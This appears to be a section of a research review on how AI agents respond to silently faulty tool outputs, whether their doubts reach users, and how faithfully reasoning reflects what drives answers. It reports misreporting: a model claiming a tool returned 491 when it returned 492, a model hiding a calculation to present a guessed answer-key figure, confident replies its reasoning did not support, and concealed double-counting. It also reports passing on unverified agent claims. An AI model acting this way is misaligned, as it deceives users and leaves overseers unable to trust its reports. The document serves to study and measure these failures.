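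The flaw in these tasks left a pattern in the simulator's fitting errors that random noise would not produce. Opus 5.5 identified the missing physics in 35% of runs at its default setting and 93% at its maximum. One helpful kind of new experiment was to heat the sample gently, so that the effects the simulator ignored became small. Opus 5.5 did this in only 8% of runs at the default setting and 18% at the maximum. Weston and colleagues conclude that it recovered mostly by choosing better among the data it had. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, ran gentle-heating experiments in 70% of runs at its default setting, and so collected data that the flawed simulator could handle.

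In one task, the sample's conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator used a constant value. Opus ran only experiments with strong heating and reported a conductivity of 1.2 (range 0.80 to 1.75). The true value at room temperature was 0.70. A straight line through two of Opus's own results, extended back to zero heating, gives 0.71. Opus could have found that answer by thinking more, without another experiment. Astra ran experiments with gentler heating and reported 0.70.

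When an agent can get fresh evidence, deliberation seems to matter most for deciding to get it and then judging which result to trust. A test by Kaynar and colleagues, which used explicit permission errors, not silent ones, suggests that the benefit of having a way to recover depends heavily on the model. They normally blocked agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4, their only reasoning model, went from 9.7% to 81.9% correct on tasks with a permission error, while the smallest Llama model went from zero to 4.2%. These two models differ in far more than reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

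When an agent can't get new evidence, thinking longer can only reveal what its existing evidence implies. Opus 5.5's evidence implied a great deal, but in the headphones example the evidence supports only an estimate of how often such prices are out of date. An agent with that estimate can't correct the $89 price, but it can warn the user that the price may have changed.

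## Whether a model's doubts reach the user

An agent that suspects the $89 headphone price is out of date may never tell the user. If an agent doubts a query that returned "Store A", it might answer "Store B" and add that the query returned something else. It might also answer "Store B" without mentioning the query's result, which is called silent correction. Or it might answer "Store A" without mentioning any doubt, even though it noted the conflicting row in its reasoning.

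When a model corrects a wrong tool output without saying so, the user gets the right answer, but nobody has a reason to fix the query. The next agent to run it may then pass on the wrong answer, "Store A".

Reasoning models sometimes discard correct tool output, so the override can also be the mistake. If the agent shows the user only its own figure and not the tool's, the user doesn't know there is a disagreement to look into.

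### Right answers without comment

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 study of how agents revise their beliefs, measured how often agents recover without acknowledging the error. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agents used the ReAct format, writing a thought before each action. The researchers altered one tool output that the answer depended on, in one of six ways, and then let the agent continue with correct tool outputs.

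They did this 3,175 times with three models. The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. It did so without explicitly acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong in 54.8% of the judged runs, and acknowledged the error in 32.7%, so about 63% of the recoveries were silent.

Many of these agents may never have doubted the false information. Later searches returned true information, so an agent could find the right fact in the next article without comparing it with the false one. It might also have known the answer from training. The 54.8% is therefore an upper limit on silent correction in the strict sense, where an agent suspects a value and replaces it without saying so. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when it was fluent but wrong.

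GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 71% to 78%. Both are instruct models, so the gap isn't evidence about extended reasoning. But because GPT-4.1 recovered so often, a team that looked only at final answers could run it on a faulty search tool and see almost nothing wrong.

### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

Agents that adopt a false value rarely warn the user. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with web search and a code tool, and only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false value included a warning. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in about half of the search runs where it adopted the false answer. For the other 13 models, the rate was 1.5%.

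Muse readily warned users, but its judgment about which results to use was only about average. It adopted the plausible false search answers in 67.7% of runs, compared with a 14-model average of 68.0%. Still, a user given the wrong chancellor is better off with a warning than without one.

The models sometimes had doubts even when they didn't warn the user. The two Qwen3 thinking models nearly always mentioned a conflict before giving a false number from the code tool, and they also did so in 50% and 59% of the runs in which they adopted a false search answer. The correct answer appeared in their reasoning in 18% and 29% of those search runs, much less often than with the code tool, probably because a model can recompute a sum but has to remember a fact such as who is chancellor.

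The starkest example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Among the search runs where it adopted the wrong output and a reasoning summary was available, 62.8% of the summaries mentioned a conflict, but none of the answers in those runs warned the user. The GPT models' summaries mentioned conflicts much less often, between 4% and 15% of the time. However, Google and OpenAI provide only summaries of the reasoning, which could omit doubts that were in the full text.

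The tasks may have discouraged models from mentioning their doubts. The code task asked for the value of an expression to three decimal places, which a model might read as a request for only a number. OpenAI suspected that strict output formats had a similar effect when GPT-5.2 described images that were missing. This explanation is less convincing for the web search task, where the user asked an ordinary factual question.

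Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt that told six models to report conflicts and explain the basis for the final answer. Adoption of false values fell only slightly, from 75.4% to 72.0% with search, from 39.0% to 38.0% with a sub-agent and from 40.2% to 38.6% with the code tool. Adoption is the wrong measure for this prompt, because an agent that repeated the false value with a clear warning would have followed the instruction and still counted as adopting the value.

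### Does thinking make agents say less?

Another concern about reasoning models is that they may express doubts only in their reasoning, which the user might never see. If an agent without thinking works through a problem in its reply, the user can read its hesitations, but an agent that reasons separately may include only the conclusion in its reply.

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, which tested agents that talk to customers. The agents handled returns for a shop, changed airline bookings or operated a phone. In the main comparison, the agent had to call a "think" function before every other action, including every reply. No tool returned false data, so the study is about openness in general rather than the disclosure of faults.

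The researchers broke each reply into single statements and had a model sort them into requests to the user and disclosures, such as an available flight or a rule about refunds. With compulsory thinking, nearly every model disclosed less. Replies also became shorter. This table gives the average number of long replies per task in the shop and airline tests, where a long reply has at least 150 tokens:

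| Model | Without compulsory thinking | With compulsory thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | 1.42 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 3.09 | 3.04 |

The last three models are reasoning models, which deliberate before replying even without a "think" function. Their long replies fell by about 21%, 19% and 2%, compared with 65% or more for the other four models, and the changes for Gemini and GPT-5 could be due to chance. The study is therefore decent evidence that giving an instruct model a private place to think makes its replies terser, but weak evidence about reasoning models, because the experiment didn't test them without thinking.

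Agents that gave shorter replies also tended to do worse. All six models tested completed fewer shop tasks with the "think" function than without it. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 57.9% and GPT-5 from 75.2% to 73.2%. On the airline tasks, five of the six did worse, and Gemini fell from 58% to 20%. Telling users less is unlikely to explain Gemini's drop, because its replies hardly got shorter. It may have coped badly with the compulsory function.

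One of the study's examples shows how hard it is to tell a withheld fact from a missed one. A customer wanted to return several items and cancel a garden hose, but the shop could cancel only the whole order that contained the hose. The agent that ran without thinking explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent with thinking asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the rule, and the task failed. Its thoughts hadn't mentioned the rule either, so it had overlooked the problem rather than kept a doubt to itself. Asking it to be more open would have helped only if that also made it look again.

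Li and colleagues then added an instruction to prioritise giving the user information. Average success across the shop and airline tasks rose by 2.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for Gemini and 2.9 for DeepSeek. They call this a reliable improvement, which seems too strong, since there were only 50 airline tasks and each one is worth two points. They gave the instruction only to agents without compulsory thinking, so they didn't test whether it reverses the losses that thinking causes.

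### A tool that returned 492

When a model silently corrects a tool's error, its answer doesn't mention the tool. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes went further and misreported what the tool had returned. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for that model describes a test in which a tool gave 492 as the answer to a maths problem when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 ignored the tool's output and told the user that the tool had produced 491.

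This resembles Transluce's finding that o3 claimed to have run code it couldn't run, except that here the tool call was real and the answer was right. It is worse than silence for anyone responsible for the tool, because a person judging the tool by the agent's replies would count this as a success. Anthropic describes the behavior as occurring when a result was inaccurate or surprising, and some surprising results are true. In those cases, an agent that reports the value it expected replaces good data with its own guess and attributes the guess to the tool.

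Anthropic first suspected deliberate deception because features that it associates with deception and software bugs were active. Features are patterns in a model's activity that researchers have linked to a concept. The company then built an attribution graph, which traces how features contribute to a particular output, and found a more ordinary cause. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, that earlier value influenced the output more than the tool's 492 did, so the model reported 491.

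After the model wrote 491, features associated with deception became active. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and its output described the reply as deceptive. When the researchers had Opus 4.6 predict the user's next message, it produced questions such as "are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the model didn't intend to deceive when it made the substitution but then registered that its report was false, and the user still received that report.

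If that account is right, the model never weighed 492 and rejected it, and what little doubt it had came after the correction. There would be no moment when it noticed the fault, decided to overrule the tool and chose not to say so.

Anthropic doesn't give a rate for this behaviour. An automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that misrepresented tool results were among the most common concerning behaviours. It also found a few answers that sounded confident although the model's private thinking had noted uncertainty. The model was still being trained, so these findings don't show how often the released version does either.

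### Later Claude models

Anthropic's later models seem to be more open about faults. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports markedly improved honesty in agent tasks. Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes a test that comes close to a silent fault. The model receives a small program and has to use it to analyse a dataset. Either the data have a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the program mishandles them, for example by recording broken measurements as zero, which produces a believable average with no error message. Opus 5 identified the problem every time, as did Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, another Claude model. Anthropic describes these flaws as obvious, and the model could inspect both the code and the data. The result is encouraging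 for companies whose agents can do the same, but a company can't infer much from it if its agent sees only "Store A, $450,000".

Opus 5's replies were less open about its uncertainty. Anthropic had models summarise about 1.5 million training episodes and review roughly 400 transcripts in full. The clearest concerning pattern was confident answers, mostly in mathematics, that the model's thinking didn't support. In one episode, the model was given a puzzle about the diagonals on an unfolded cube. In its thinking, it recalled that the answer to such puzzles is commonly B, and it chose B because it had no clearer picture. Its reply explained that only one option kept the diagonals consistent when folded, as if it had checked.

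In another case, which Anthropic found while monitoring its internal use, the model had to calculate a firm's net working capital. It got 3,300, which wasn't among the options, and guessed that the answer key said 3,600. It then noted in its thinking that showing the full subtraction would reveal the inconsistency, so it left out a figure and presented 3,600 as the result. This is an unusually clear example of the third kind of case, because the model knew that the number didn't follow and deliberately hid this from the user. Anthropic found misleading accounts at least this serious in under 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

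Neither example involves a false tool result, but a model that turns its own guess into an analysis could do the same with a query result it didn't trust. In evidence closer to tool use, internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents it directs without verifying them. A draft of the card left out how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents, which Mythos 5 pointed out when Anthropic had it compare the draft with internal discussions. Anthropic plans to study such settings in future assessments.

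The trend also isn't consistent across models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, gave Claude models research tasks in which earlier steps had already undermined the work, and counted how often a model's reasoning conflicted with its output. The rate was 2.7% for Opus 4.7, 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 1.6% for Opus 5, but 15.6% for Mythos 5. These tasks are very different from sales queries. Still, the rates differed nearly tenfold between two models released by the same developer in the same year, so a finding about one reasoning model may not hold for another.

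### Reading doubts from the reasoning

Besides the gap between a model's reasoning and its reply, there is a gap between what influenced the model and what it wrote in its reasoning. This second gap affects every study that counts doubts by reading text.

Chen, Benton and colleagues measured this second gap with hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer chain of thought doesn't necessarily reveal more of what influenced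 the answer.

A false tool result can work like a hint. A model might settle on 492 because the tool returned it, then write out a calculation that leads to it. The reverse can also happen, as when Opus 4.6 replaced the tool's answer with its own earlier one. Both models in the hint experiment are old, and a model has less reason to discuss a hint than a tool result it asked for, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to agents.

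Newer evidence suggests the problem persists. Anthropic examined an early version of Opus 5 with a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. While auditing expenses, the model noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point included the thought that a grader probably wouldn't care, although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

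Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a doubt and a plan to disclose it, but no explanation for why the note never appeared. The descriptions were written by a model and could be wrong. Anthropic also chose the transcripts because other monitors had flagged them, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. By contrast, the Opus 4.8 card describes that model's written reasoning as a good reflection of what it does next.

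The effect on a count of doubts can be large. Let D be the share of trials in which the agent really suspected the false value, v the chance that it wrote down a suspicion it had, and f the chance that it reported a problem without suspecting that value. The share of trials with a written doubt is then

W = vD + f(1 − D)

and solving for D gives

D = (W − f) / (v − f)

In Kraishan's results, W is 58.8% for silent faults and f is 26.8% for fault-free trials. If agents always write down their suspicions (v = 100%), they suspected the false value in about 44% of silent-fault trials. If they write down only 70% of their suspicions, they suspected it in about 74%. Nobody has measured v for tool faults, so these rates can't show whether agents miss most silent faults or suspect most of them.

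The comparison between reasoning and instruct models has the same weakness. Suppose that both kinds suspected a fault in 60% of trials. The reasoning models would then show the 9.3-point deficit that Kraishan found if they were 15.5 points less likely to write a suspicion down where the judge could read it. A difference of that size is plausible, given that the two models in the hint experiment were 14 points apart.

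Researchers can also look for doubts in a model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues trained probes to tell correct code tool replies from false ones, using three models' activity just after the tool had replied. The probes were almost perfect, scoring between 0.993 and 1.000. Yet GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models, adopts more than half of such false numbers, so it often didn't use information that was available in its own activity.

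The probe's success doesn't show that the model doubts the reply, because half of the false numbers had the wrong sign and a probe might respond to an odd-looking value that doesn't affect the model's answer. To test whether the signal affects behaviour, the researchers took the average difference in activity between false and correct replies and added it to the models' activity as they wrote. Adoption generally fell. Accuracy on the false replies improved for Qwen3-30B but not much for the other two, and at the strongest setting all three models also lost accuracy when the tool was right. The signal seems to make models more suspicious of the tool without giving them a better answer.

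Disclosure is easier to measure than doubt because the reply to the user either contains a warning or doesn't. A developer can also detect some silent corrections with a program that compares the reply with the tool log. Such a program would find that Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the tool's output when the log had 492, and it would flag an unexplained "Store B" where the log had "Store A". If an agent doubts "Store A" but reports it anyway, the reply matches the log, and the only sign of doubt may be a sentence in the reasoning.
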